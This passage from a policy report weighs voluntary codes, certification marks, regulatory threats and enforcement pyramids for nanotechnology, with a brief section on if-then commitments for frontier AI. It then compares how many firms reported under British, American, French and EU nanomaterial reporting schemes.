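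An unaudited code may still have some influence, because managers may come to accept its principles and a court may use it to decide what reasonable care required. Marchant (2014), in *'Soft Law' Mechanisms for Nanotechnology*, admits that participation in the voluntary schemes had been disappointing and proposes liability and insurance as ways to increase it. Lloyd's interest in the Nano Risk Framework shows how this could work. Pressure from liability and insurance would be weakest on firms with no insurance and too few assets to pay damages.

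Certification by an independent auditor is the more direct reply to the objection. A company follows set procedures, the auditor confirms that it has done so, and the company can then advertise its compliance. Malloy considers such schemes perhaps the closest that soft law comes to hard law, according to Technology Law Source's *nanotechnology and soft law* (2012).

One such scheme, CENARIOS, already existed for nanotechnology. A Swiss consultancy and the German testing company TÜV SÜD developed it in 2006. It required companies to assess the risks of their products, monitor scientific and legal developments, and prepare for a crisis. TÜV SÜD would audit each company and award a label. Abbott and colleagues found no public sign of activity after the certification standard came out in 2008, and in 2012 they described the scheme as apparently stalled. Such a scheme solves the problem of trust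 only if companies are willing to pay for certification.

Marchant and colleagues proposed a mark called "Tested NT" to make a certificate more attractive. A manufacturer could put the mark on an individual product after meeting four conditions. First, it would have to publish data on the product and withhold none of it as confidential. Second, it would have to run at least one toxicity test from an approved list, such as an animal inhalation study for a product that people might breathe in, and a worrying result could lead to further tests. Third, it would agree safety practices with a government agency and publish them. Fourth, once the product was on sale, it would collect reports of harm and sponsor studies of people exposed to the product.

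For practical reasons, the manufacturer would do the testing and issue the certificate itself. Tested NT would therefore lack the independent auditor that the usual reply to the objection relies on. Instead, a federal agency would supervise the scheme and could withdraw the mark and punish fraud.

Marchant and colleagues knew the dangers of self-certification from TRUSTe, a privacy mark for websites. Companies, including some notorious privacy violators, certified their own compliance, paid a fee and displayed the mark. One survey purported to show that sites with the mark were 50 per cent more likely to violate privacy norms than sites without it, as adverse selection would predict.

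Public test results and penalties for fraud would make Tested NT harder to abuse. Marchant and colleagues expected companies to submit their safest products first and to hold back any with doubtful results. They welcomed this, because an early accident with a certified product could destroy confidence in the mark. As the mark became familiar, shoppers would begin to distrust products without it, so more manufacturers would have to test theirs.

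That last step depends on shoppers knowing enough to notice a missing mark. In a 2007 American survey that Paddock cites, 71 per cent of people had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. A manufacturer with a doubtful product could leave the word off the label, and few customers would wonder why the product had no certificate. The mark would do even less for a factory's neighbours, because shoppers have little reason to pay for the neighbours' safety.

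## The case for voluntary action backed by law

Customers may never notice which manufacturers protect their neighbours, but a firm also has a reason to take voluntary precautions if it thinks they will spare it a stricter law. Supporters of a third position start from this incentive and treat the choice between voluntary codes and binding rules as a question of which should come first and how to combine them. People on the other two sides accept part of this view. Davies wanted binding rules but supported the EPA's voluntary programme, and Marchant and colleagues wanted a federal agency to supervise their Tested NT mark.

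### What the threat of a law can buy

A regulatory threat is the prospect that a government will impose binding rules if voluntary action falls short. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator who offers a firm an agreement while legislation remains possible in the background. Let M be the cost to the firm of complying with the law, q the chance that the law passes if there is no agreement, and V the cost of the voluntary measure. A firm that refuses can expect to pay q × M on average, so it accepts the agreement only if

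V ≤ qM.

If compliance would cost $10 million, a 30 per cent chance of legislation justifies spending up to $3 million on voluntary action to avoid it, and a 5 per cent chance justifies up to $0.5 million. The Canadian and French versions of Responsible Care fit this pattern, since the stricter of the two codes came from the industry that faced a threat of legislation.

The condition does not include the size of the possible harm. A firm would pay no more to prevent a meltdown than a skin rash, unless the greater danger made legislators more likely to act or the law more expensive. Some precautions also cannot be bought in part. If the law would require a $10 million containment system with no cheaper version, a 30 per cent chance of that law will not persuade a firm to build it.

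The condition gives the most a firm will pay, but the actual amount depends on bargaining. Suppose the law would prevent $20 million of harm at a cost of $10 million, while a firm choosing its own methods could prevent $3 of harm for every $1 spent. If the regulator turns down a deal and the law has a 30 per cent chance of passing, the expected net benefit is $3 million. A voluntary measure costing $1.5 million has the same net benefit, so the regulator would accept any measure costing at least that much. The firm would pay up to $3 million, its expected cost if there is no deal. A $3 million measure would prevent $9 million of harm, compared with an expected $6 million from waiting for the legislature, but a $1.5 million measure would prevent only $4.5 million. Segerson and Miceli accordingly conclude that such agreements can improve or worsen environmental protection, depending partly on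 who has the bargaining power and how strong the threat is.

Firms may also act before any regulator approaches them. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett assume that people who want a law must first spend money on organising and lobbying. Suppose a law would be worth $8 million to a factory's neighbours, and a campaign certain to succeed would cost them $5 million. They would gain $3 million by campaigning. But if the firm first makes improvements worth $3.1 million to them, the law would add only $4.9 million, less than the campaign would cost. The neighbours end up slightly better off than if they had campaigned for the law, and the firm avoids it. Maxwell and colleagues also found that American firms cut their toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, which they treated as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation.

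Everyone gains in this example because the campaigners are the only people at risk. If the law would also have protected residents of a distant city who took no part in the campaign, they lose that protection and nobody has bargained for them. Most potential victims of a catastrophic technology are in the same position.

### Threats to a whole industry

The threat of a law is much weaker when many firms share it, because each firm can free ride on the others. Suppose ten firms each face a 30 per cent chance of a law that would cost them $10 million, and each firm that joins a voluntary scheme lowers that chance by three percentage points. Joining saves a firm an expected $0.3 million, and the other nine firms get the rest of the benefit. Each firm would spend only a tenth of what it would spend if it were alone. In an industry of 100 firms, with each one lowering the chance by 0.3 points,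 the expected saving from joining falls to $30,000 per firm.

*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models a government that sets an emissions target for a whole industry and threatens a tax if the industry misses it, and finds that some firms still have an incentive to take part even when others do not. A fixed target can make each participant indispensable. If the target in the ten-firm example costs $11 million to meet, four firms could pay $2.75 million each, which is less than the $3 million that avoiding the threat is worth to each of them. If one left, the other three would have to pay about $3.7 million each and would give up. So the four stay, even though the other six pay nothing.

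A stronger threat could even reduce the number of firms that act. If missing the target were certain to bring in the law, two firms would be willing to pay $5.5 million each, and the other eight could do nothing. This may be acceptable for a pollutant that mixes in the air, where only total emissions matter, but it is a poor way to prevent an accident that any one of the ten plants could cause.

### The enforcement pyramid

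A regulator can avoid much of this free riding by threatening firms individually. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, propose that regulators begin with persuasion and use harsher measures only against firms that resist. They picture the measures as a pyramid, with the most frequently used at the bottom:

1. Persuasion
2. Warning letter
3. Civil penalty
4. Criminal penalty
5. Suspension of the firm's licence
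6. Loss of the licence

The regulator moves up the pyramid when a firm resists and back down when it cooperates, a strategy that game theorists call tit for tat. A second pyramid, for whole industries, starts with self-regulation and rises to detailed government rules with automatic punishment.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that an agency that can escalate to severe sanctions will seldom need to use them. A manager takes a polite warning seriously if ignoring it could eventually lead to the plant's closure. Intermediate sanctions matter too, because few firms would believe a threat to close a plant over a minor breach.

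The EPA was in a poor position to use this method when it invited nanomaterial firms to volunteer data. It had weak powers over chemicals already on the market, so a firm that ignored the invitation had little reason to expect stricter action.

An agency with strong legal powers may not use them. Ayres and Braithwaite report that by 1982, early in the Reagan administration, the EPA's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27 per cent of their 1977 peak. After a public backlash, they were 30 per cent above that peak in 1984. The federal workplace safety agency imposed no penalties above $100,000 in Reagan's first term but 57 in his second. So q in the earlier calculation can change greatly within a few years, while a firm may need decades to recover the cost of a safer plant.

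Gradual escalation is also dangerous where the first serious failure could be a catastrophe. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) objects that a regulator may then have to go straight to the higher levels. If inspectors visited a plant every two years and moved up one step at each visit, a firm that never cooperated would keep its licence for ten years after the first attempt at persuasion. Braithwaite's online summary, *Responsive Regulation*, describes a presumption in favour of trying milder measures until they fail, but for an engineered pathogen the evidence of failure might be an outbreak.

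Regulators who cooperate with firms for years may also come to serve the firms' interests. Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving citizens' groups a formal part in the process, so that an outsider can object if regulators favour the firms. Such groups may not want the role, as the campaigners' boycott of the Nano Risk Framework showed.

### Company rules with legal force

Under enforced self-regulation, firms write their own safety rules and a public authority approves and enforces them. It belongs in the middle of the second pyramid, between self-regulation and detailed government rules. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed that each company draft rules for its own operations. After hearing from citizens' groups, an agency would approve the rules or send them back to be strengthened. The company would pay for an internal inspection team, and government inspectors would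 check that the team was independent and tough enough. If managers overruled the team, its director would have to tell the agency or face criminal prosecution. Breaking the company's approved rules would be an offence.

Braithwaite based the proposal partly on interviews with executives, many of them in the pharmaceutical industry. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year and gave advance warning. Company inspectors could also do things that officials legally could not. One manager, who suspected that laboratory staff were recording weak samples as full strength, secretly slipped in some known weak samples. Braithwaite thought companies could inspect themselves well, but he expected them to ignore their inspectors when the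 advice was expensive and had no early payoff, so he wanted the law to back the inspectors.

The proposal suits nanomaterials in one respect, because each manufacturer could write rules for the few formulations it handles. But the EPA's few nanotechnology staff would have had to read a separate set of rules from every company, closely enough to find what was missing. Braithwaite also accepted that the government would still have to inspect firms directly if they were too small to afford an inspection team. By the survey that Breggin and Carothers cite, roughly 800 American nanotechnology firms could have been in this group.

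The term has caused some confusion in nanotechnology policy. Malloy points out that some writers apply it to any voluntary programme that government and industry run together, including the EPA's. But the EPA's programme did not give legal force to any company's rules. American nuclear operators came closer to Braithwaite's idea after Three Mile Island, when they created their own inspectorate alongside the federal regulator.

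### Voluntary schemes as trial runs

A voluntary scheme can also help a government write a better law. In *Voluntary Initiatives, Regulation, and Nanotechnology Oversight* (2010), Daniel Fiorino, an environmental policy specialist at American University, classified voluntary initiatives and the partnerships behind them, compared the nanotechnology schemes with older environmental programmes, and assessed which factors made success most likely. According to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which published the study, he concluded that voluntary initiatives can complement regulation, help prepare for it or, in some cases, operate without it.

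These roles call for different tests of success. NIOSH's recommended exposure limits complement the law if they protect workers whom no binding limit covers. A reporting programme prepares for a law if an agency learns from it which questions firms can answer, even if few firms take part. A scheme that has to work alone needs much higher participation, because no other measure covers the firms that stay out. A programme with few participants can therefore be a useful trial even if it fails as a safeguard.

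In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky argues for trial runs. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have specified protections in place if its AI system gains a specified dangerous ability, and to delay the system if they are not ready. Karnofsky's main example is the ability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He suggests that the promise might apply once a person with a college education but no relevant expertise would have more than a 10 per cent chance of success with the system's help, given about $50,000 and six months. The developer would then have to prevent users from obtaining such help and terrorists from stealing the system.

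People who disagree about the danger can support the same commitment. Those who expect the dangerous ability soon will expect strong protections soon, and those who think it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than testing. Meanwhile, companies can learn which tests work. Karnofsky sketched a timeline in which voluntary commitments would spread over one or two years, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and legislators might have proven practices to write into law after about two years. California and New York moved faster, passing laws in 2025 that require large AI developers to publish and follow safety policies of this kind, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

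Karnofsky does not think the voluntary stage is enough. He expects commercial competition to override companies' promises in the long run, and more developers to acquire dangerous abilities as costs fall. He suggests that early commitments could include an escape clause, letting a company stop complying if a less careful rival were close to overtaking it. The clause would protect responsible firms from a competitive disadvantage, but it would also release them from their promises when competition was most dangerous.

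### When voluntary action removes the threat

A combined approach can defeat itself, because firms volunteer for fear of a law, but their volunteering may persuade people that the law is unnecessary. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on this with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict environmental regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. Supporters of a code hope for full participation, but a weak code that every company joins may be the most effective way to prevent a law.

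The experiments measured opinion, and a change in opinion does not always change legislation. But governments have also held back in some cases. Böhringer and Rutherford report that campaigns for voluntary climate agreements led several rich countries to suspend plans for carbon dioxide taxes and other measures. Malloy gives two older examples, the petrol additives tetraethyl lead and MTBE, which became entrenched in commerce while regulators studied them and tried voluntary initiatives. These cases do not prove that governments would otherwise have acted promptly, since the industries also had other ways to resist. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), a theoretical paper, Egorov and Harstad similarly find that the option of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay.

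Governments can reduce this problem by deciding in advance whether the law will take effect on a fixed date or after a trigger, such as a missed target. The two options affect firms differently. If voluntary action lowers the chance of a law from q to r, a firm will spend at most (q − r) × M to obtain that reduction, where M is the law's cost to the firm. The table applies this formula to a firm for which M is $10 million, using illustrative percentages.

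| Arrangement | Chance of law if firms do not act | Chance of law if they do | Most the firm would spend to avoid the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague threat that voluntary action removes | 30% | 0% | $3 million |
| Vague threat that voluntary action reduces | 30% | 10% | $2 million |
| Law already passed, with a trigger | 95% | 5% | $9 million |
| Law that starts on a fixed date | 100% | 100% | Nothing |

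A trigger gives firms the strongest reason to act, but if they meet the target there will be no law. A trigger is therefore suitable only if the target would provide enough protection by itself. If the target were modest, firms could do little and still be sure of avoiding stricter rules.

If the law takes effect on a fixed date, firms cannot hope to avoid it by acting voluntarily, though some may start early to spread the cost. The advantage of a fixed date is that a voluntary code can no longer delay the rule. In the earlier example of workers who handle a hazardous material, even a code that few firms adopt would then be worth having. The legislature could still postpone the date under pressure from industry, but it would have to do so openly.

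Either method requires someone to write the law early, when little is known. This is hard for an exposure limit and much easier for a reporting rule, which mainly needs a list of questions. The EPA could have paired its 2008 programme with a rule requiring every manufacturer to report its data if it had not volunteered it by the end of 2009. The rule would have applied to each firm separately, so none could have relied on the others' cooperation. But the agency would have had to go through formal rule-making first, or at the same time, and a voluntary programme was appealing partly because it avoided this work.

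For a technology with catastrophic potential, the trigger must also be something officials can observe before anyone is harmed, such as a failed audit or a low rate of reporting. The triggers in Karnofsky's commitments are test results, but a worrying result obliges only the company to act. A legislature could attach a legal duty to the same result, as long as someone other than the company ran the test.

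## How many firms report under voluntary and mandatory nanomaterial schemes

Between 2006 and 2020, authorities in Britain, the United States, France and the European Union set up five schemes, two voluntary and three mandatory, to find out which nanomaterials firms were handling and what properties those materials had. The mandatory schemes did not consistently bring in more firms than the voluntary ones. France's mandatory scheme produced tens of thousands of reports, though most of the technical data in them was unusable. In the United States, 29 companies and trade associations joined a voluntary programme in just over ten months, while 37 firms reported in about six years under the mandatory rule that followed.

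### Britain's voluntary scheme

In March 2006 the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) sent a plan for two years of voluntary reporting to more than 120 interested parties and received 37 replies. Most supported the plan. Some asked for a compulsory scheme instead, so that the participating firms would be representative. Civil society groups wanted the government to prevent releases of loose nanomaterials until the risk could be assessed. Defra (2006) replied that it did not have enough evidence to justify compulsion, and promised to act quickly if the reporting showed a need for further controls.

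This argument was slightly odd, because the scheme was meant to collect the missing evidence, and a duty to answer questions does not depend on proof of danger. Defra acknowledged in the same document that very little was known about the risks.

Defra made the scheme easy to join. It covered engineered nanomaterials that were not fixed in a solid and had at least two dimensions of up to 200 nanometres, twice the usual limit. Universities and waste handlers could report as well as manufacturers, importers and users. Participants could leave parts of the form blank, send data they had prepared for another government, or submit through a trade association. Defra promised confidentiality and did not ask for new animal tests. It also set no minimum quantity. One argument against a minimum, which proved correct, was that the government was unlikely to be overwhelmed with data.

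Defra's voluntary reporting scheme opened in September 2006 and was due to run for two years. Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme* reports that the responsible minister, Lord Rooker, appealed for as many organisations as possible to take part. About a year later Defra had received nine submissions, seven from industry and two from academia, with none in the most recent quarter. Bergeson (2007), in *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*, reports that a committee of government advisers wanted clearer guidance so that more organisations would take part and submit better data.

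The total was still nine in May 2008. By then Defra was helping to fund a telephone survey to learn more about the companies in the field (Bergeson 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The total eventually reached 11, nine of them from industry (EPA 2009, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report*). Unclear guidance may have discouraged some firms, but it probably does not explain why nearly all of them failed to report, given how little Defra required.

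### The American voluntary programme

The EPA concluded from other countries' experience that voluntary reporting needed confidentiality, outreach and deadlines, and it included all three in its own programme. Staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and spoke about the programme at over 30 meetings. The basic part gave firms six months from the launch on 28 January 2008 to submit whatever data they already had, in any format. Firms that joined the in-depth part would sponsor new tests.

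The EPA also forecast how many firms would report, so actual reporting can be compared with the forecast, which is not possible for Britain. In a filing with the White House budget office, EPA (2007) estimated that about 600 firms made or used nanomaterials, 120 of them large and 480 small. It assumed that half the large firms would report on two materials each and a quarter of the small firms on one each, for a total of 180 firms and 240 submissions over three years.

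The forecast was weak because the estimate of 600 firms came partly from a count of nanotechnology companies worldwide, and the participation rates were assumptions. One commenter warned that the totals might be too high and that the EPA should not judge the programme by them. The EPA conceded that it might have overestimated, but kept the figures because the commenter had offered no alternatives.

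By the end of the six months, 16 companies and trade associations had reported on 91 materials. By 8 December 2008, the totals had risen to 29 participants and 123 materials, and seven more companies had promised submissions. If all seven had submitted, there would have been 36 participants, a fifth of the forecast. These counts slightly understate participation because one trade association can represent several manufacturers. The participants listed in EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* in October 2008 included associations for carbon black and synthetic silica.

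The shortfall was much smaller for materials than for firms, because the average participant reported on about four materials, compared with a forecast of 1.3. The EPA had expected 144 submissions in the first year, each covering one material, and participants reported on 123 materials in just over ten months. A few committed organisations, including the large chemical companies BASF, Dow and DuPont, supplied data that the EPA had expected from a much wider group.

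To estimate coverage, the EPA compared the submissions with a public database of nanomaterials for sale and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' public inventory of consumer products. It identified 91 chemicals already in commerce that firms were probably selling in nanoscale form. The submissions covered 28 of them, or 31 per cent. Participants reported commercial production, rather than research, for only 15 of those 28, or 16 per cent of the 91.

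The EPA's voluntary scheme covered only about 10 per cent of individual materials. The same chemical in two particle sizes counts as two materials, so a participant could report one version and leave dozens of others unreported. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) put coverage below 10 per cent of more than 1,000 materials. The EPA's lists included foreign suppliers, so coverage of the American market alone may have been somewhat higher.

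Most submissions described a material's physical properties, uses and handling, but very few included the most important data, which were studies of toxicity and of what happens to the material in the environment. Many of the materials existed only for research. Participants claimed much of the information as confidential, which limited what the EPA could publish. WilmerHale's *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data* (2008) informed potential participants that they could conceal even their own names and the identity of the chemical. Two of the 25 on the October list withheld their names.

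The in-depth part did worse. The EPA had imagined five to 25 participants at any one time, but only four companies agreed to take part, all offering carbon nanotubes or other carbon nanoparticles. The agency concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials."

As a side effect, the programme helped the EPA enforce the law against selling new chemicals without pre-market review. The EPA thought that 18 of the materials might count as new chemicals, and it followed up with several companies that should have notified it about their nanotubes or fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms). But this follow-up also gave any firm unsure of its legal position a reason to stay out of the programme.

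The EPA called the programme successful, and in the same report said it would consider making reporting and testing compulsory. Denison, who had withdrawn Environmental Defense's support in 2007, noted that a diverse group of advisers had urged the EPA more than three years earlier to develop compulsory reporting rules alongside the programme. They had also wanted the basic part to last no more than six months. The EPA instead launched an open-ended programme and was not preparing a compulsory rule.

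### The American reporting rule

The compulsory rule took effect in August 2017, more than seven years after the voluntary programme ended. The questions were almost the same, and the EPA based part of its paperwork estimate on the earlier programme. It expected a typical report to take about 140 hours and cost a firm nearly $10,800. Firms had a year to report on materials they were already making or processing, and after that they had to report only new forms.

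EPA (2017) forecast that 165 manufacturers and 1,788 processors would file 2,559 reports in the first year, and that the three-year total would reach 3,129. A processor is a firm that buys a nanomaterial and prepares it for sale, for example by mixing it into a coating. The firm counts came from two market reports and a company directory published between 2007 and 2009, roughly a decade earlier.

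After the initial deadline passed, the EPA lowered its estimate to 285 reports a year. The calculation in the 2020 edition of EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)* adds 86 reports from 165 manufacturers, who would each file about once every two years, to 199 from processors, who would file one each. The EPA's summary calls these 285 reports "respondents".

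The EPA expected 855 reports over the three years to August 2023 and received 27. Ten came in 2021, ten in 2022 and seven in the rest of the period. According to the 2024 edition of the EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules*, 37 manufacturers and processors had reported since 2017, less than 2 per cent of the number the EPA had expected in the first year.

The EPA responded by changing its forecast to nine reports a year. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024) lists a total of 16 potential respondents. The estimated burden on industry fell from about 40,000 hours a year to 959. The EPA attributed almost all of the fall to using actual rather than expected submissions, and did not discuss whether firms were breaking the rule. Its more recent filing, *Consolidation of Certain Reporting and Recordkeeping under Section 8*, keeps the forecast of nine reports but states that thousands of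 products on the market use nanoscale materials.

There is little evidence of how the reports have been useful. An agency that renews such a rule must describe how it has actually used the information. In 2024 the EPA described how its scientists would use the reports to assess risks, but it gave no example of a decision that had depended on one.

### France and the European Union

France has required yearly reports since 2013 from firms that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form. The national register received about 52,000 reports for 2013 to 2017, far more than any other scheme has received.

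However, about 90 per cent of the data on the materials' characteristics, such as particle size, shape and coating, was unusable. Without this data, an official may learn that a firm sold nanoscale silica but not which kind, and so cannot match the product with the right toxicity study. The register is therefore much more useful for identifying who handles nanomaterials than for assessing their risks.

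The European Union added its nanomaterial requirements to REACH, its general law on chemicals. Firms already had to register substances they made or imported in quantities of at least one tonne a year. From January 2020 they also had to describe any nanoscale forms of those substances and supply safety information on them. The authorities expected this to affect about 300 substances, but by February 2020 firms had made only 95 submissions, covering 36 substances. Several firms can make submissions for the same substance.

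That is 12 per cent of the expected number, but the count was taken within two months of the start. It shows that most firms were late, but not how many eventually complied. Lateness still matters because the rule was meant to give regulators the information before people are exposed.

### Why the counts mislead

The table sets out the five schemes. "Forms" are versions of one chemical that differ in properties such as particle size or coating.

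| Scheme | Who reports | Minimum quantity | How often | Expected | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, voluntary, 2006–08 | Makers, importers, users, researchers, waste handlers | None | When the participant chooses | No forecast | 11 submissions |
| United States, voluntary, 2008–09 | Makers, importers, processors, users, researchers | None | When the participant chooses | 180 firms and 240 submissions in three years | 29 companies and associations, 123 materials, by December 2008 |
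| France, compulsory, from 2013 | Makers, importers, distributors | 100 grams a year | Every year | No comparable forecast | About 52,000 reports for 2013–17 |
| European Union, compulsory, from 2020 | Makers, importers | 1 tonne a year | On registration, with updates | About 300 substances | 95 submissions for 36 substances by February 2020 |
| United States, compulsory, from 2017 | Makers, importers, processors, except some small firms | None | Once for each form | 285 reports a year (2020 forecast) | 27 reports in three years; 37 firms since 2017 |

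The French total is so large partly because manufacturers and distributors each report every year. If one manufacturer sold a single powder through ten distributors for five years, together they would file 55 reports. Under the American rule, the manufacturer would report once, and distributors that only resell the powder would not report at all. If every powder followed this pattern, 52,000 French reports would represent fewer than 1,000 powders.

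The minimum quantities differ even more, at 100 grams a year in France and one tonne a year under REACH. The French count would therefore include many small suppliers and laboratory products that REACH leaves out, even if every firm obeyed both laws.

The American total is low partly because of exemptions. The rule excludes some small firms, materials that firms have reported to the EPA as new chemicals since 2005, and information that they had already supplied under the voluntary programme. The firms most willing to cooperate in 2008 may therefore have had little left to report in 2017. The eight-firm difference between the totals of 29 and 37 is thus not a reliable measure of how many more firms report when the law requires it.

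Comparing each scheme's results with its own forecast avoids some of these problems, because the forecast used that scheme's definitions. In its first year, the American voluntary programme attracted 16 per cent of the firms expected over three years. The American mandatory rule produced 3 per cent of the expected reports over three years. Either the EPA greatly overestimated the number of firms the rule covered, or most of the covered firms ignored it.

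### Testing the explanations

Weak enforcement is the obvious explanation for the American result. The EPA's 2024 filing allows 236 hours a year for the agency's own work on the reporting rule, about six weeks for one employee. This work includes answering questions, processing reports and reviewing confidentiality claims, but not looking for firms that have failed to report. Inspectors elsewhere in the EPA may do that, so the filing is only suggestive evidence of weak enforcement.

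A firm that considers only money has little reason to report if nobody checks. A report costs about $10,800 by the EPA's 2017 estimate. If a firm that doesn't report has a 1 in 50 chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $540,000 before reporting is cheaper. Firms also obey laws out of habit and concern for their reputation, but a small processor may never have heard of the reporting requirement. The voluntary programme at least involved letters and telephone calls to named companies.

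A bad forecast could also explain much of the gap. If all firms complied, the EPA overestimated the number of firms more than fiftyfold. That is conceivable for processors, which are scattered across many industries and hard to count, but harder to believe for manufacturers. Even if all 37 firms that reported were manufacturers, 128 of the expected 165 would still be missing. Some may have closed or stopped making nanomaterials since the directories appeared, but probably not three-quarters of the 165.

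The exemptions explain less than they seem to, because the EPA had already tried to allow for them by including only firms subject to the rule in its forecast. Even if it had overlooked the exemptions for earlier submissions, they would account for only about 300 materials, less than a tenth of the 3,129 reports in the forecast. By January 2017 firms had notified it of a little over 180 nanomaterials as new chemicals, and volunteers had reported on at least 123. The exemption for small firms could account for more if the EPA misjudged their sales, since most nanotechnology manufacturers have fewer than 20 employees.

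Definitions may explain some of the rest. Under the American rule, a firm has to judge whether its material has the required new properties, and one that has sold the same fine pigment for decades can plausibly decide that it does not. The French rule covers manufactured nanoparticles whether or not their properties are new, so firms have less room to make that argument. But a wide definition is not enough to bring in reports. Britain had the widest of the five, with a size limit of 200 nanometres and no minimum quantity, and received the fewest submissions.

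Confidentiality explains poor data better than it explains missing reports. American firms could protect trade secrets under both the voluntary and the mandatory scheme, so secrecy cannot easily explain the low response to the mandatory one. It does prevent outsiders, such as rival firms and independent toxicologists, from checking confidential data. Secrecy between firms may also have made the French data worse. A distributor often knows only what its supplier discloses, and a supplier that considers a material's coating a trade secret has good reason not to disclose it. The distributor can then meet the deadline only with a vague or incomplete report.

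France's legal duty to report produced the 52,000 reports, but officials did not do the checking that would have made them usable. The French case shows that officials have to reject useless reports as well as find the firms that do not report. If a register accepts incomplete forms, firms have no reason to spend money on measuring their particles.

Even perfect enforcement would not have filled the largest gap, which was in toxicity data. The basic part of the American voluntary programme and the 2017 rule asked only for information that firms already had or could reasonably obtain, so a firm that had never tested a material had no toxicity data to report. The same was largely true of the British scheme. A mandatory reporting rule can reach firms that would not volunteer, but it does not generate new data unless it also requires tests.

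### What pre-market review obtained

Firms reported more steadily under the EPA's pre-market review. They had notified the agency of more than 50 nanomaterials by January 2009, more than 180 by January 2017 and more than 275 by 2024. Notifications averaged about 14 a year from 2017 to 2024, compared with the nine reports a year that the EPA now expects under the reporting rule.

The difference in numbers is modest, but firms have very different incentives under the two systems. A company submits a notice because it wants to manufacture something and needs the EPA's decision before it can legally start. Reporting under the 2017 rule gains a company nothing except compliance with the law, and the information might lead to new restrictions.

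The EPA also acted on the notices, ordering tests of effects on health and the environment in addition to its usual limits on use and exposure. Under this system, manufacturers are responsible for filling gaps in the data. In 2010, makers of carbon nanotubes responded to a demand for testing by offering to test a representative set of materials. Under the voluntary programme, only four companies had been willing to discuss new tests.

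Pre-market review still depends on firms recognising that the law applies to them. Some makers of carbon nanotubes had assumed their product was legally the same as graphite, which was already on the EPA's list of existing chemicals. In October 2008 the EPA published a notice stating that the two were not legally the same. The voluntary programme showed that several companies had failed to submit notices that the law required. Nobody knows how many others have also failed to do so, so the total of more than 275 does not show how complete the reporting is.

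The system also excludes a large class of nanomaterials by design. The EPA treats a chemical as new only if its molecular identity is new, regardless of particle size. A firm that starts making nanoscale titanium dioxide needs no pre-market review under this system, because ordinary titanium dioxide has been on the list for decades. The EPA introduced the 2017 reporting rule to obtain information about such materials, and it now expects nine reports a year on them.

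## Whether voluntary programmes make nanomaterial and chemical plants safer

Whether a firm takes part in a reporting scheme is not a reliable sign of how well it protects its workers. Surveys of nanomaterial workplaces give some idea of what firms do, but they rely on managers' own accounts. The evidence on chemical plants is better, because American law makes them disclose their toxic emissions every year and economists have used the figures to compare members of voluntary programmes with non-members. They found no evidence that the industry's main code reduced pollution, but some evidence that it reduced accidents in its early years.

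### What managers reported about nanomaterials

*Health and Safety Practices in the Nanomaterials Workplace* (Conti, Killpack and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey of firms and laboratories in North America, Asia, Europe and Australia. In 2006, 82 of the 357 organisations invited took part (23 per cent). Most of the 82 were firms, and most had fewer than 50 people handling nanomaterials. More than half of the responses came from Asia, probably because respondents there already knew the people conducting the survey.

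About 82 per cent of the organisations recommended protective equipment for work with nanomaterials, 70 per cent had a safety programme or formal training specifically for nanomaterials, and 63 per cent recommended a respirator or dust mask. But 68 per cent of those that answered the question did not monitor the air for nanoparticles, so they could not tell how well their precautions worked.

The survey also asked organisations whether their own nanomaterials posed any special risk. Thirty-five said no, 25 described a risk, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. The table compares what the first two groups did.

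| Practice | Organisations that described a special risk | Organisations that saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Safety programme or training for nanomaterials | 22 of 25 | 19 of 35 |
| Compulsory protective equipment | 20 of 25 | 21 of 35 |
| Monitoring of workplace air | 14 of 25 | 7 of 35 |
| Special disposal of nanomaterial waste | 7 of 25 | 3 of 35 |

Organisations' practices did not always match their beliefs about risk. More than half of those that saw no special risk had a programme anyway, perhaps as a precaution. Of the 25 that did describe a risk, 11 did not report monitoring the air and 18 had no special method for the waste. Gloves and training are cheap to add to an existing safety programme, whereas monitoring takes specialised instruments and someone who can interpret the results.

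Whether an organisation took precautions for nanomaterials seems to have depended heavily on whether it already had a safety department. Of the 60 organisations with a general safety programme and staff to run it, 46 had added precautions for nanomaterials. None of the nine organisations that had neither a programme nor staff had done so. These precautions were not purely voluntary, because American law, for example, already requires employers to provide a safe workplace.

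Some of the precautions were also poor. Several respondents turned off their fume hood fans when they handled dry powder, to avoid losing material, and relied on the glass screen to protect the worker. Two organisations that worked only with dry powders recommended nothing better than dust masks. Four monitored the air with devices that cannot detect nanoscale particles. One advised workers who had inhaled particles to consume milk and unrefined sugar, a remedy with some support from experiments on rats. Thirty-one organisations complained that they lacked useful information or consistent guidelines, which a good code could help to provide.

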